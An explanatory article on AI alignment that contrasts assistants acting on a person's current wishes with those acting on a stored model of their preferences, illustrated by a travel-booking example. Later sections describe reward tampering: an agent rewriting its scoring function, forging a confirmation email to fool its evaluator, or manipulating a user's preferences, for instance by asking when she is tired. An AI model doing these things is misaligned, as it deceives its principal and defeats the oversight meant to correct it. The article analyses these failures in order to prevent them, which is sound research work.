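# AI systems that follow a person's current wishes and systems that act on a stored model of them

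## Two ways to act on someone's behalf

An AI system that acts for a person can follow what that person wants at the time, or a model of the person's wishes that it learned earlier. Most working assistants do both. The choice between them is a topic in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. It matters more in practice now that assistants have grown from single-task tools into agents such as OpenClaw, which can handle a user's messages, files and calendar for months. People change over that time, and an agent that misses the change can repeat the same error across interactions, according to *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026), a test of how well such agents remember their users' preferences. A deeper worry is that a system might keep acting on its learned model after the model no longer matches the person, and even when the person objects.

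The *principal* is the person on whose behalf a system acts and whose wishes should direct it. This is usually, but not always, the person typing. *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* (2026) contains conversations in which a caregiver asks for advice about an elderly patient and favours an inferior course of action. The models asked what the patient wanted, or suggested finding out, in only 12.6% of the replies in which they first gave in to the caregiver.

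A system can represent the wishes of the person it acts for as a *pointer*, a goal that refers to whatever that person wants, without describing it. For example, "Bring table six what they ordered" doesn't specify a dish. The system can instead hold a *stored model* (a copy), a representation of the person's preferences that it learned from past evidence and uses in later decisions.

### Ana's flights

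Ana has an AI assistant that books her travel. For two years she chose the cheapest flight every time. Then she injured her back, and now she wants direct flights.

The function U_t represents what Ana wants at time t. It scores every possible booking, with higher scores for those she prefers. Û_s is a model of her wishes that the assistant fits to the evidence up to time s, such as her past choices and her remarks about them. The hat is standard statistical notation for an estimate.

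An example with invented numbers shows how the two approaches can lead to different choices. Suppose Ana's score for a flight is minus its price, minus a charge for how much each change of planes bothers her. Before the injury, that charge was about $40 per change. The assistant has to infer it from her bookings. She kept taking the cheapest fare, and the smallest extra price she ever refused to pay for a direct flight was $60, so any charge below $60 would explain her choices equally well. The assistant settles on $30, and the error does her no harm because $30 and $40 lead to the same bookings. After the injury, the charge rises to $400. Her next trip offers a flight with one change for $240 and a direct one for $390. The old model scores these −270 and −390, so it favors the cheaper flight. By Ana's present wishes, they score −640 and −390. If the assistant follows the model, she ends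 up worse off by the equivalent of $250.

A current-wishes design chooses by the best evidence about U_t that it has when it acts, including Ana's answer if it asks her:

> choose the booking a that maximises E( U_t(a) | D_t )

Here D_t is all the evidence up to time t, and E stands for an average over the things Ana might want, weighted by how probable the evidence makes each of them. A stored-model design acts at time t but uses the earlier estimate:

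> choose the booking a that maximises Û_s(a), where s is earlier than t

The current-wishes design also needs a model of Ana, because it has to average over what she might want. Its goal is U_t, which is unknown, and the model is a guess about U_t that anything Ana says can revise. If she writes "direct from now on", the system revises its guess and changes the booking. (A system that relies on her answers may also gain from influencing them, which is a separate problem.) In the stored-model design, the model Û_s replaces U_t as the goal, and the formula has no term for her message.

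Much work on preference learning leaves out the time subscripts. It usually assumes, as *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) describes, that people act nearly optimally, with some random error, on preferences that stay the same. If that were true, U_t would be one function for all t, and an old model would be wrong only for lack of data. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) instead treats a person's reward function (a score of the same kind as U_t) as the output of some learning method, applied to the person in a particular state of mind. A later run can return a different function, and in almost any domain it will if enough time passes; the paper's example is two runs on the same person 80 years apart. On this view there may be no single true function behind the results, and Û_s is better understood as a record of Ana's values at time s than as an imprecise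 estimate of fixed values.

A stored model can give the wrong answer when a person's situation changes, even if their wish stays the same. Before her injury, Ana would already have paid extra to reach a wedding on time, while still liking cheap fares. *PairPref* (2026) tests AI assistants on cases like this by holding a preference and a request fixed and varying only the circumstances, so that the assistant should follow the preference in one version and set it aside in the other. A memory entry such as "prefers cheap flights" records much less than U_t, which scores whole bookings in their circumstances.

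### The range of designs

Some designs fall between taking orders and running on an old copy, and they can be arranged by the age of the model, t − s. For Ana, they would work as follows.

| Design | What settles a booking | After the injury, if Ana tells the assistant | After the injury, if she says nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction for each step | Ana's own choice | Direct flight | Direct flight, since she still chooses |
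| Estimate revised at every decision | All evidence up to that moment | Direct flight from the next booking | One change, until the assistant asks or she complains |
| Model refreshed on a schedule | Evidence up to the last refresh | One change until the next refresh, then direct | One change, until a refresh picks up other signs |
| Frozen model | Evidence up to a fixed date | One change, indefinitely | One change, indefinitely |

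The revised estimate has a mathematical counterpart in the *assistance game*, in which a human and an assistant share a reward but only the human knows the preference that determines it. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) analyses a version played over many rounds, in which the human's preference may change between rounds. In each round, the human acts on their present preference and the assistant sees that action before responding, so it always has current evidence of what the human wants. The analysis also fixes the whole sequence of preferences before play begins, so nothing the assistant does can alter them. This makes the mathematics manageable, but in practice an assistant may influence what a person wants.

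*MAESTRO* (2026), a system that helps people book cinema tickets, falls between following instructions and acting on an estimate of what the user wants. Under its rules, it acts when the user has made a clear choice, suggests an option when a stored preference picks out a best match, and asks when nothing the user has said separates the options. A preference for low prices would allow it to sort seats by price but not to buy the cheapest one. The system also updates stored preferences when they change, deletes those the user withdraws, and keeps any conditions attached. Conditions matter because without one, a preference such as "cheapest, for short trips" would apply to every trip.

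People disagree about where on this range their assistant should be. *PrefIx* (2026), a study of how agents adapt to such preferences, includes profiles of one user who wants to confirm every action and another who wants the agent to act automatically. Like any other preference, this one can go out of date. Ana may have been happy with automatic booking until it booked her a flight with a change of planes when she had a bad back.

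### Why anyone stores a model

Choosing each flight herself gives Ana what she wants, but it takes up the time she got an assistant to save. It also protects her less than the table suggests, because it only works if she reads what she approves. Claude Code, the programming agent of the AI company Anthropic, used to ask its users by default before it ran a command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how people who faced many such requests stopped paying close attention to them. The company later tested this on 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, as the programmer Simon Willison explained in August 2026, a clearly dangerous command replaced one ordinary request. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while an automated check would have caught 89% of such commands, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Anthropic was testing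 its own product, and paid testers may guard a machine less carefully than its owner would. Even so, approval given without thought is poor evidence of what a person wants, and an assistant that relies on it can depart from U_t even while asking permission for everything.

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argues that advanced AI can take the form of many bounded services and need not be a single agent with goals of its own. He treats human attention as scarce, and to use less of it he proposes a learned model that predicts human approval. The model would be trained on the enormous record of what people do and how others judge it, including news, novels, advice columns and court records. It would supply common-sense defaults and screen out plans that people would plainly reject.

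A model of what someone would approve of would not settle every case. When a system can't confidently predict whether a person would approve of a plan, but they would probably care about it, Drexler says the system should consult them. For example, an assistant might be unable to predict whether Ana would accept a night in an airport to save $200, but it can predict that she would want a say. Drexler also notes that predicting whether people would approve of an outcome is separate from predicting the outcome, so a system with a flawless model of approval would still accept a plan whose bad effects nobody foresaw.

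A general model of this kind also helps a system act for someone new. The proactive assistant in *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026) first learns typical patterns of preference from conversations with simulated users, then adjusts to each real user from light feedback on that user's own device. Without the first stage, it would have to start by asking each user many questions.

Speed is another reason. Drexler gives defensive missiles, vehicle control and financial trading as cases in which waiting for a human means losing. But he limits the argument to tactical decisions like these. For strategic decisions, he thinks quality matters more than speed, and a system able to make excellent decisions could just as well offer people excellent options to choose from. He adds that people normally revise long-term strategies as circumstances and preferences change. Similarly, in Ana's case,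 a fare that expires in five minutes may justify booking without asking her, but it doesn't justify keeping the cheapest-fare rule for another two years, during which there was ample time to check it.

Finally, people sometimes can't be reached. If an airline cancels Ana's connecting flight while she is in surgery, the assistant must either act on its stored model of her or do nothing, and doing nothing can strand her.

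These are all reasons to keep Û_s available for when asking Ana would be too burdensome or take too long, but they don't justify ignoring an answer she has already given. *Vision* (2026), a proposal for assistants that track what they don't know about their users, combines asking the user with consulting a stored model. The user can set a limit on questions and correct the model with remarks as brief as "not true for me" or "only when I am alone".

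### Accuracy and responsiveness

A copy's accuracy is different from the system's responsiveness to correction, though the two are easy to confuse. A copy is accurate if the choices it recommends score well by U_t. A system *tracks* its principal if new evidence about what the principal wants changes what it does. In the two years before the injury, a frozen model of Ana would have been accurate without tracking her. An assistant she started using yesterday might be very inaccurate but track her well. If it proposes a window seat and she says aisle, it books the aisle.

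For two years every design in the table books the same flights, so an observer who saw only the bookings would have no grounds for choosing among them. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) gives a rough indication of how often such a record would mislead. It includes 1,554 trajectories, each of which follows one persona's interest in one category over time. The persona kept returning to the category in 77% of them, and the interest faded in 13%. These are personas, and returning to a topic is looser than wanting the same flight again. But if real preferences behave at all similarly, a frozen copy of them would pass most spot checks.

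Tracking concerns what the system would do if Ana's wishes were different and she gave some sign of it. *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not* (2026) similarly defines an answer as resting on a fact about the user if changing the fact's current value would change the substance of the answer, whether or not the answer mentions the fact. For example, Ana's confirmation email reads "cheapest fare booked" and doesn't mention changing planes, but the booking still depends on her not minding a change.

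Correcting the copy does not by itself restore tracking. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), which tests how memory distorts agents' answers, includes cases where an outdated memory still influences the reply although the agent has recognised the newer one. Ana's file could say "direct flights since March" while the search still ranks flights by price. A copy can also be wrong from the start. In an example from *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026), an assistant made a suggestion about audiobooks and the user changed the subject to a passport. The memory software recorded the suggestion as the user's own preference, and all four agents tested later made purchases based on it without checking. Nothing about the user had changed, so this error is not *staleness*, which arises when a person or their circumstances change after the system made its copy. A refresh that reread the same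 false entry would not correct the error.

Tracking also does not guarantee *deference*, which means letting the principal's present decision override the system's own estimate of what is best for them. Suppose Ana asks for a direct flight and the assistant treats her request as evidence to weigh against two years of cheap bookings. It tracks her, since the request shifts its estimate, but the shift may be too small to change this booking. An assistant that defers to Ana books the direct flight even if its estimate still favors a cheaper one.

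Stored preferences can also reduce the evidence that would correct them, because a user who never sees an alternative has little chance to say they would have preferred it. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) tested language models on twenty questions, such as whether to buy term or whole life insurance, where the right answer depends on the user's priorities and a good assistant would lay out the trade-off. With neutral entries in memory, the models decided for the user in only 0–3% of answers. A stored preference for short answers raised that to 38% for Gemini and 33% for DeepSeek, but only to 3% for a model called Luna. In another condition, with a preference planted in memory, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was asked whether to take the train or the plane to Edinburgh with two young children. It recommended the train and gave only the train's advantages.

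## Identifying what a person's values refer to

Ana and her assistant describe a flight in the same terms: a price, a departure time, and a number of changes. That made it easy to write U_t as a score for bookings. But Ana cares about changes of plane because she wants her back to heal, and a booking doesn't record how her back is doing. People want many things of this kind, such as a child's happiness or a friend's sincerity. A system that acts on such wishes needs some way to tell what in the world they refer to, whether it learns them from Ana today or from a model of her it stored last year.

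John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, described this problem in *The Pointers Problem* (2020). People's concepts seem to them to refer to real things, and the problem is to identify which things, if any, they refer to. The goal "whatever Ana wants" doesn't describe her wishes, but her wishes still have to be about something.

### Values depend on things nobody observes

Wentworth replaces the person with a simplified one: a Bayesian agent, which holds its beliefs as probabilities and updates them correctly on evidence. Its *world-model* M is the set of beliefs it uses to explain what it observes and predict what its actions will do. M consists of many variables, written X, linked by cause and effect. The agent follows this rule:

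> choose the action a that maximises E_M( u(X) | do(a) )

The utility function u scores states of the world. E_M averages those scores, weighting each state by its probability under M if the agent takes action a.

Most of the variables in X are *latent*, meaning that the agent infers them without observing them directly. Eyes receive light, and the mind infers trees, cars and other people's moods. The inputs to u are the true values of these variables, not the agent's estimates. Someone who wants a friend to be happy doesn't get what they want if the friend smiles without being happy, and they may never find out. Wentworth gives the example of paying someone to etch your name on a plaque and launch it out of the solar system. If the plaque came off at the last minute, you would have lost what you paid for without ever knowing.

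A system that learns from people's judgments can easily confuse the thing they value with their estimate of it. Wentworth imagines an AI that shows him pictures of possible worlds and asks him to rank them. In one world, a mass killing is taking place in an obscure country. If the pictures don't show it, he ranks that world the same as a peaceful one. If they do, it is probably through news broadcasts, and the AI may learn only that he dislikes mass graves in the news.

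Suppose, for illustration, that u is −100 if the killing takes place and 0 if it doesn't. A person who sees news coverage is 99% sure of a killing and scores the world −99, while a person who sees none thinks a killing is 1% likely and scores the world −1. An AI that maximises these scores gains 98 points whether it prevents the killing or keeps reporters away.

The AI could instead describe its possible actions and ask the person to rank them. The person would then rank them by E_M( u(X) | do(a) ), which is a good guide only if M predicts the actions' effects well. People can't trace every effect of a large plan, and their beliefs may be wrong. Some actions may involve concepts they don't have, as when someone asks a premodern thinker about genetic engineering.

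A system can't learn everything a person values by watching their choices, because those choices don't depend on how the person values the parts of the world they can't affect. Suppose a person's utility function u is a sum f_1(X_1) + f_2(X_2) + …, with a term for the happiness of each person alive. If a decision affects only X_3, the person can compare the options by f_3 alone. Wentworth values the happiness of a random person in Mumbai, but he can't predictably affect that person, so he never has to work out that term and would make the same choices without it. A system that learned u from his choices would have no grounds for including the term, and the omission would matter once the system could affect people in Mumbai.

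### Why a helper gets stuck

Suppose Ana asks for direct flights because she believes that a disc in her spine slips out of place when she hurries between gates, and that it will heal if it stays in place. Her assistant has a better medical model, which contains no variable for whether the disc is in place because discs bulge or tear rather than slip. The assistant also correctly predicts that nine hours in one seat will set back her recovery more than two short flights with a walk between them.

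The assistant could use Ana's world-model, M. It could then compute the expected score of every flight, because M contains every input to u. But M wrongly predicts that the direct flight is better for her back, so the assistant would book the flight that harms her.

Or the assistant could use its own world-model, N, which predicts the effects of each flight correctly but has different variables, Y, in place of X. One of the inputs to u is whether the disc is in place, and N has no variable for that. So the assistant can predict what each flight will do to Ana's spine, but it can't use u to calculate how much she would like the result.

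To use N, the assistant needs a translation φ that takes a state described in its own terms and returns one described in Ana's:

> choose the action a that maximises E_N( u(φ(Y)) | do(a) )

De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, used the same construction for an agent that replaces its *ontology*, the set of things that exist in its world-model. He wanted φ to depend on the structure of the two models, not on the labels of their states, and he wanted the connected models to make similar predictions about what the agent would sense. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) formally defines a translation for a simpler case, in which the AI and the human each describe events by a list of features. The translation is a linear function that turns the AI's list into the human's list for every possible course of events.

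These definitions make clear what a translation has to do, but they don't guarantee that there is exactly one. The assistant could count Ana's disc as "in place" when she has no pain, when she can lift her suitcase, or when a scan shows no bulge. In her world-model these always occur together, so she has never had to choose between them. In the assistant's model, one can occur without the others, and a strong painkiller would stop her pain without removing the bulge or enabling her to lift her suitcase.

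Sometimes a person values something that doesn't exist. Wentworth's example is a person who values the happiness of ghosts. Many people with this value could learn that there are no ghosts and carry on without harm. In 2021 Abram Demski, the researcher from whom Wentworth took the problem's name, offered a harder version. Someone's reasons for being honest, working hard and not murdering relatives all depend on pleasing the ghosts of their ancestors. An AI might predict how this person would react to learning the truth, but the person might not trust that reaction as a guide to what they ought to value.

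A review posted under *The Pointers Problem* suggests a partial solution. Because people learn, it treats a person's world-model as a starting point rather than a fixed description. In its formal version, the person has a coarse picture of the world and many detailed hypotheses, each with a map back to the coarse picture. Utility depends only on the coarse picture, so it still has inputs whichever hypothesis turns out to be true. If Ana's coarse picture is that her back either works or doesn't, the slipped disc is one hypothesis about why, and she can drop it without losing track of what she wants. This approach handles mistakes about mechanisms well. But the coarse picture can't change, so the approach doesn't help someone whose coarse picture contains ghosts.

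### Demski's division of the problem

Demski thought people were discussing several problems under one name, and he separated five of them. He took for granted that they matter because pursuing an approximate version of someone's values hard enough tends to go wrong.

*Amplification* concerns the limits of human thought. People can't evaluate whole worlds, so it is unclear what it would mean for them to apply their values more accurately than they do now. One proposal is to have AI systems debate a plan in front of a person, so that the person hears objections they would have missed.

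*Compressed pointers* are goals, such as "cooperate with people", that a system could have before it knows much about people. Such goals are hard to specify in training without rewarding the system for tampering with the feedback or manipulating the people who give it.

*Identifiability* is whether the evidence could ever single out one set of values. *Ontology mismatch* is the problem that Ana's disc illustrates. *Wireheading and manipulation* are the risks that a system tampers with its own feedback or changes people's values to make them easier to satisfy. Solving one of these problems doesn't solve the others. An assistant that shared all of Ana's concepts could still be wrong about which of them she cares about. It could also know that she cares about her disc without knowing what to do about it.

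Demski's main example of ontology mismatch is depression. People talk about depression as a single hidden condition that causes low mood, poor sleep and tiredness. Many psychologists think it is a set of problems that reinforce one another, with no common cause. Suppose people want to eliminate depression but can't keep all those links in mind, while an AI understands the links but has no variable for depression. The AI ought to be able to help them more effectively than they could help themselves. But it must not just persuade them that depression is cured, and it would do the job badly if it adopted their cruder model.

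Wentworth's approach would look for the best translation between the two models. Demski doubts that this is the right aim, because there may be no good translation, and a system should then fail gracefully instead of acting on the best one available. He proposes that an AI should pursue people's values using models that those people believe are accurate about the things they value. For example, a patient can believe that a highly trained psychiatrist is a better judge of their depression than they are, even if they couldn't follow the psychiatrist's theory.

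Demski's condition requires the patient to believe that the AI's estimate of their depression is well correlated with the depression itself, as the patient conceives of it. If the AI instead aimed to match the patient's own estimate, it could succeed by fooling the patient.

Under the proposal, people judge experts instead of outcomes. This is often easier because experts have track records. It is harder when nobody can check the record, as with the plaque on the spacecraft, and a system might also become good at seeming reliable. Still, the condition gives a helper a definite target when its concepts don't match the person's, without requiring it to adopt the person's mistakes.

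### What behaviour leaves open

Even if Ana and her assistant share every concept, the assistant still has to learn what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that it can't learn this from her behaviour alone.

They describe a person with two parts. A reward function R scores what the person could do in each situation. A planner p turns R into behaviour and contains all of the person's skill, bias and confusion. Together they produce a policy π, which lists what the person does in every situation:

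> p(R) = π

An observer can see π but not p or R. For any reward function whatever, some planner produces the observed behaviour. The simplest such planner ignores R and always returns π. Applied to Ana's two years of cheap flights, the result allows readings such as these:

| What Ana wants | How she chooses | What she books |
|---|---|---|
| To save money | She usually picks what she likes best | Cheapest flight |
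| To spend as much as possible | She reliably picks what she likes least | Cheapest flight |
| Nothing at all | She would book the same flights whatever she wanted | Cheapest flight |
| To do exactly what she does | She takes the action with the highest immediate reward | Cheapest flight |

Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows the person's policy π perfectly, so further observation won't help. An assistant that guesses the person's reward function wrong could do great harm. Without some assumption about the planner, the process that turns a reward function into behavior, whatever the assistant does, its loss will be at least half of the worst possible loss for some reward function.

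Scientists usually prefer the simplest explanation that fits, but on Armstrong and Mindermann's measure of complexity, the sensible reading of Ana is no simpler than the strange ones. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. To go from Ana the saver to Ana the failed spendthrift, the program only has to reverse the sign of the reward and reverse the planner to match. This adds a few symbols, so the two explanations are about equally simple.

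The reading on which Ana wants nothing is even simpler. Any planner and reward that explain π can also be used to compute π, since a program can apply the planner to the reward. So no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest program for π. The planner that ignores R needs only that program and a few extra instructions, so it is close to the minimum length.

A realistic explanation probably needs more, because it has to include the size of each of Ana's biases. Armstrong and Mindermann point out how much detail that takes. For instance, irrelevant numbers seem to influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Judgments about what counts as irrational also vary between cultures, and people's reports of their own values can change with the order of the questions. This part of the case is an argument, not a proof. Program lengths also depend on the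 programming language, and the proofs assume one in which operations such as reversing a sign are short to write.

People do work out what others want, and they often agree about it, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions beyond simplicity. They call these *normative assumptions* because they concern which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Anyone who reads the table will reject the failed spendthrift at once because they know what people are like, not because that reading is complicated.

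This also affects assistants that ask questions. What Ana says is part of her behaviour, and a person who always chose what she liked least might also say the opposite of what she wanted. A system can learn what Ana wants from her message "direct from now on" only if it already treats sincere requests as a guide to wishes. A language model can learn to do this from human writing, in which people often explain one another's motives. Whoever trains it to rely on those explanations still makes a normative assumption, although a reasonable one.

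### Concepts that any good learner would find

Wentworth's essay also suggests a partial answer to the problem of mismatched concepts. The concept "tree" refers to a pattern that occurs in many places on Earth, and examining one tree helps predict what others are like. An alien or an AI with a very different world-model could benefit from noticing the same pattern. Researchers call such concepts *natural abstractions*. If most of the concepts in human values are natural abstractions, a capable AI will already have close matches for them, and the translation φ should be easy to find.

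Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, worked out when one agent can be sure that its concept has a counterpart in another agent's model. The two agents make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X_1 and X_2, but may explain them differently. In the example from *Why Care About Natural Latents?*, one agent treats some numbers as rolls of a biased die while the other predicts them with a complicated neural network. Each agent has latent variables that account for everything X_1 and X_2 have in common. A latent Λ is *natural* if it meets two conditions:

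- Mediation: for anyone who knows Λ, X_1 provides no further information about X_2.
- Redundancy: X_1 alone is enough to work out Λ, and so is X_2 alone.

Temperature is an example. In a container of gas at equilibrium, any small region is enough to estimate the temperature. Once the temperature is known, the motion of the molecules in one region gives almost no further information about their motion in a distant one.

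If the first agent's Λ is natural, the second agent's latent determines it, however strange the second agent's model is. By redundancy, X_1 and X_2 each carry the information in Λ. The second agent's latent accounts for everything they share, so it must carry that information too. Redundancy is also necessary for a concept to be sure to translate. The second agent might use X_1 or X_2 itself as its latent, since either trivially accounts for what the two share, so the concept must be recoverable from each of them.

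If the conditions hold only approximately, the translation is also approximate. In a worked example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 and notes whether heads or tails was more common in each. The batches nearly always agree unless the coin is close to fair. The theorem then guarantees that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about which side was more common, compared with 1 bit for a single flip of a fair coin.

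This guarantee is useful for an assistant and its user because it holds without either of them inspecting the other's model. But it requires both agents to make the same predictions about X_1 and X_2, and people mostly want a helper that can predict things they can't. They only need to agree about part of the world, so the theorem could apply to trees and temperatures. It doesn't apply to the effect of long flights on Ana's back, because she and her assistant disagree about it.

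Wentworth and Lorell note that natural latents also don't always exist. Depression, as Demski describes it, seems to fail both conditions if X_1 and X_2 are single symptoms. Poor sleep doesn't establish that someone is depressed. And if poor sleep directly causes tiredness, the two symptoms remain correlated even once we know whether the patient is depressed. Larger groups of observations, such as everything about a patient in January and everything in March, might do better, since Wentworth and Lorell find that grouping tends to improve their error bounds. Nobody has a general way to tell in advance which human concepts would meet both conditions.

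Work so far has concentrated on easier concepts. *A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026) criticizes the standard choice of examples, which are gases, dogs, trees and biased coins, and very rarely friendship, loyalty or goodness. It starts a list of test cases that includes monogamy and consciousness, and says experiments will eventually have to settle whether nearly all agents share some concepts. A reader of the post doubted that even "chair" would be shared that widely, because chairs are united by being suited to a sitting person.

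In *The Plan* (2025), Wentworth describes natural latents as a major foothold but not a complete theory, and says his main focus has moved to finding the next foothold. Open questions include how to get from the variables in a high-level description to the laws that relate them, and how neural networks represent the patterns they learn. One commenter objected that concepts such as love and humour may depend on how human minds work, so that a different kind of mind wouldn't find them natural, and argued that even an AI that had these concepts might not extend them to new situations as people would. *Natural abstractions*, an entry in an online review of AI safety research, estimates that the field has between one and ten full-time researchers.

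Existing AI models also provide some evidence. According to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, neural networks represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they grow, even when they learn from different kinds of data. Gröger and colleagues (2026) challenge the hypothesis on technical grounds in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that the similarity was concentrated in the early stages, where a model processes its input. The paper compares this to mammals, whose early visual processing is alike across species although their decision-making is not. On the paper's measure of similarity, untrained networks scored 0.864 and trained ones only 0.612, so some of the similarity comes from a shared design rather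 than from learning about the same world.

A similar internal structure does not show that two systems mean the same thing, as *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues. *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain* (2026) reports a shared structure in brain scans of different people looking at images, but people already have similar brains. Together, these results make it plausible that an AI would have a concept close to "tree" or "person". They give much weaker support for its having concepts close to "sincere" or "better off", which many wishes depend on.

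### What Ana's answers and records contain

In the flights example, U_t was a score for bookings. It can now be split into its parts:

> U_t(a) = E_{M_t}( u_t(X) | do(a) )

Here u_t is what Ana cares about at time t, and M_t is her world-model at that time. Her score for a flight depends on both.

When the assistant asks which flight she wants, her answer is evidence about U_t. She asks for the direct flight, the assistant books it, and sitting that long slows her recovery. The assistant tracked her wishes faithfully, but it acted on her estimate of what was good for her back. It could have told her how it predicted nine hours in a seat would affect her back, then asked again. That might have changed M_t and her answer, and the decision would still have been hers. If the assistant can't explain its prediction in terms she understands, it again needs either a translation or her trust.

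A stored model, Û_s, is a copy of the whole score, so it preserves Ana's old beliefs and concepts along with what she cared about. Suppose a physiotherapist explains her injury to her in June, and she no longer thinks of it as a slipped disc and starts asking for flights with a stop halfway. She still wants her back to heal, but a copy from May ranks direct flights first. A more careful system might have recorded the reason for her request as well as the request. But if that reason was "keep the disc in place", the system would now have a goal that Ana has given up and that has no meaning in its own medical model.

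## Acting on the principal's current wishes

An assistant that follows Ana's present wishes drops the goal of keeping her disc in place as soon as she does. To build one, a designer has to connect the assistant's choices to what Ana wants, usually through a score. Ana, or a program that stands in for her, rates her trips, and the assistant chooses whatever scores well. This can go wrong even when the scores are accurate, because a capable assistant may find it easier to change the scoring than to book good trips.

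### Using an evaluator without tampering with it

Reinforcement learning trains a system by giving it a numerical reward for what it does. Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, describe how a capable enough system might wirehead, which means short-circuiting the reward signal to collect the maximum reward for behaviour its designers didn't want. Dewey (2011), in *Learning what to value*, traces wireheading to the form of the goal, because a system that maximises reward can prefer one future to another only because it contains more reward.

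Demski built on Dewey's work to explain how a change in design removes the incentive. Suppose a box inside Ana's assistant contains a program that scores trips. A reward-maximising assistant predicts what number the box will output and tries to make that number high:

> choose the action a that maximises E( number the box will output | do(a) )

An *observation-utility* assistant instead runs the box, as it stands now, on each future it predicts:

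> choose the action a that maximises E( V_now(future) | do(a) )

V_now is the function that the box computes when the assistant plans. Suppose a direct flight earns 8, an empty itinerary earns 0, and the assistant could rewrite the box so that it outputs 10 whatever happens. The reward maximiser rewrites the box to get the 10. The observation-utility assistant scores that future with the present box, which gives its empty itinerary 0, so it books the flight without needing a rule or penalty against tampering.

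Demski compares this to the distinction philosophers draw between using a word and mentioning it. Someone who says that "Lisbon" has six letters is mentioning the word, and someone who says that Lisbon is sunny is using it. The reward maximiser pursues "whatever the box computes", which it can get more of by rewriting the box. The observation-utility assistant pursues things the box currently scores highly, such as direct flights.

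The assistant also has to predict how a change to its box would affect its later choices. Everitt and Hutter distinguish agents whose predictions account for changes to their own policy from agents whose predictions ignore them. An assistant that assumed it would always choose as it does today might change its box by accident and not account for the damage in its plans.

Tampering can also target what the evaluator sees. The assistant could leave the box alone and forge a confirmation email, so that the box registers a booking that doesn't exist. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) treats changes to the reward function and changes to its inputs as separate problems, and gives design principles that together stop either from being useful to the agent. One way to deal with the forged email is to have the box score the assistant's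 world-model instead of its inbox, since the world-model includes the fact that the email is fake. Demski thinks this handles the simple cases but leaves a harder problem, because no world-model is perfect and an assistant could exploit an error in its own.

One critic thought Dewey had misdescribed reinforcement learning. The critic argued that reward strengthens whatever processes led to it and isn't what a trained system aims at, so a network trained on good bookings may simply come to care about bookings. Demski agreed that such systems don't pursue reward by definition, but said the worry remains because training can't weed out a system that aims at the feedback itself. Such a system earns at least as much approval as one with the intended goal. The critic replied that a system might form its goals before it learns that it is being trained, and then never come to aim at the feedback.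 Demski disagreed, with low confidence. The two formulas are therefore a good guide to systems that explicitly plan to maximize a score, but a poorer guide to what training produces.

### When the evaluator is a person

Demski calls a system's tampering with its own reward the *easy* problem of wireheading. In the *hard* problem, the system changes the person it is supposed to satisfy. Suppose Ana's assistant is choosing between two plans, and both the plans and the scores are invented:

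| Plan | Score by her present wishes | Score by the wishes she will have afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A: search until it finds a good direct flight | 8 | 8 |
| B: persuade her that changing planes is no trouble, then book the cheapest fare | 2 | 10 |

Plan A doesn't change what Ana wants, so its two scores are the same. Plan B makes her easier to please. An assistant that aims for the highest rating from Ana after the trip chooses B, which scores 10 to A's 8, even though B would leave her much worse off by what she wants today.

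Suppose an observation-utility assistant has a protected box containing the instruction "score each future by how well it satisfies Ana". If that means Ana as she is in that future, the assistant can get a high score by changing what she wants, without touching the box. Protecting the box doesn't prevent this, because part of the evaluation happens in Ana's head, which is part of the world the assistant acts on.

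*Value learners & wireheading* offers a quick test for this flaw, which is whether pressing an imaginary button that rewrites human brains would raise the system's expected score. The essay's example is a system that only flags pictures of the digit 9. Even that system could gain by pressing the button if people supply updates to its utility function and it scores actions by the function it will have later.

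No real assistant has such a button, but it may not need one. In *Motivated Value Selection*, Armstrong (2015) considers an agent that learns its values by asking questions. If it understands the people it is asking, it can influence their answers by choosing whom to ask and what to ask them, or by waiting until they are tired. Ana's assistant could ask whether she minds a change of planes at the end of a long day, when she would agree to anything to end the conversation. It would get a sincere answer without lying to her.

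Scoring by Ana's present wishes would settle the choice, 8 against 2. Everitt and Hutter's formal definition of misalignment similarly holds the human's utility function fixed and measures the expected difference between it and the agent's, so an agent can't improve its score by persuading anyone. But an assistant has to infer Ana's present wishes, and some of its evidence arrives after it has influenced her. If it treats her later remark "I don't mind changing" as evidence of what she wanted all along, plan B looks good again. To discount the remark properly, the assistant needs a correct account of how her words depend on her wishes and on its own persuasion. Armstrong and Mindermann's result means that it can't get that account from behaviour alone.

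### Helping the current human

Demski discusses a proposal to help only the person as they are at this moment. This is the current-wishes rule, applied each time the assistant acts, except that U_t now scores the whole future that follows from an action. Plan B might change what Ana wants next week, but next week's wishes don't count in today's score. Demski suggests using Ana as she was an instant earlier, so that the assistant's next action can't already have affected her. The rule still permits persuasion that she wants. If she hates her fear of long flights and would like someone to talk her out of it, the assistant may try. It may also try if it wrongly infers that she would like that.

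The drawback is that the assistant becomes as inconsistent over time as Ana is. On Monday she wants to save money, so it buys a cheap ticket that she can't change. On Tuesday she decides she would rather leave a day later, so it buys another. She has now paid twice, as she might have done without an assistant. Demski thinks this may be the best anyone can do, because a system can't be fully aligned with someone who isn't fully aligned with herself. A reader objected that a system as inconsistent as a person isn't necessarily as safe, because a much more capable system that reverses course when she does could do far more damage than wasting a ticket.

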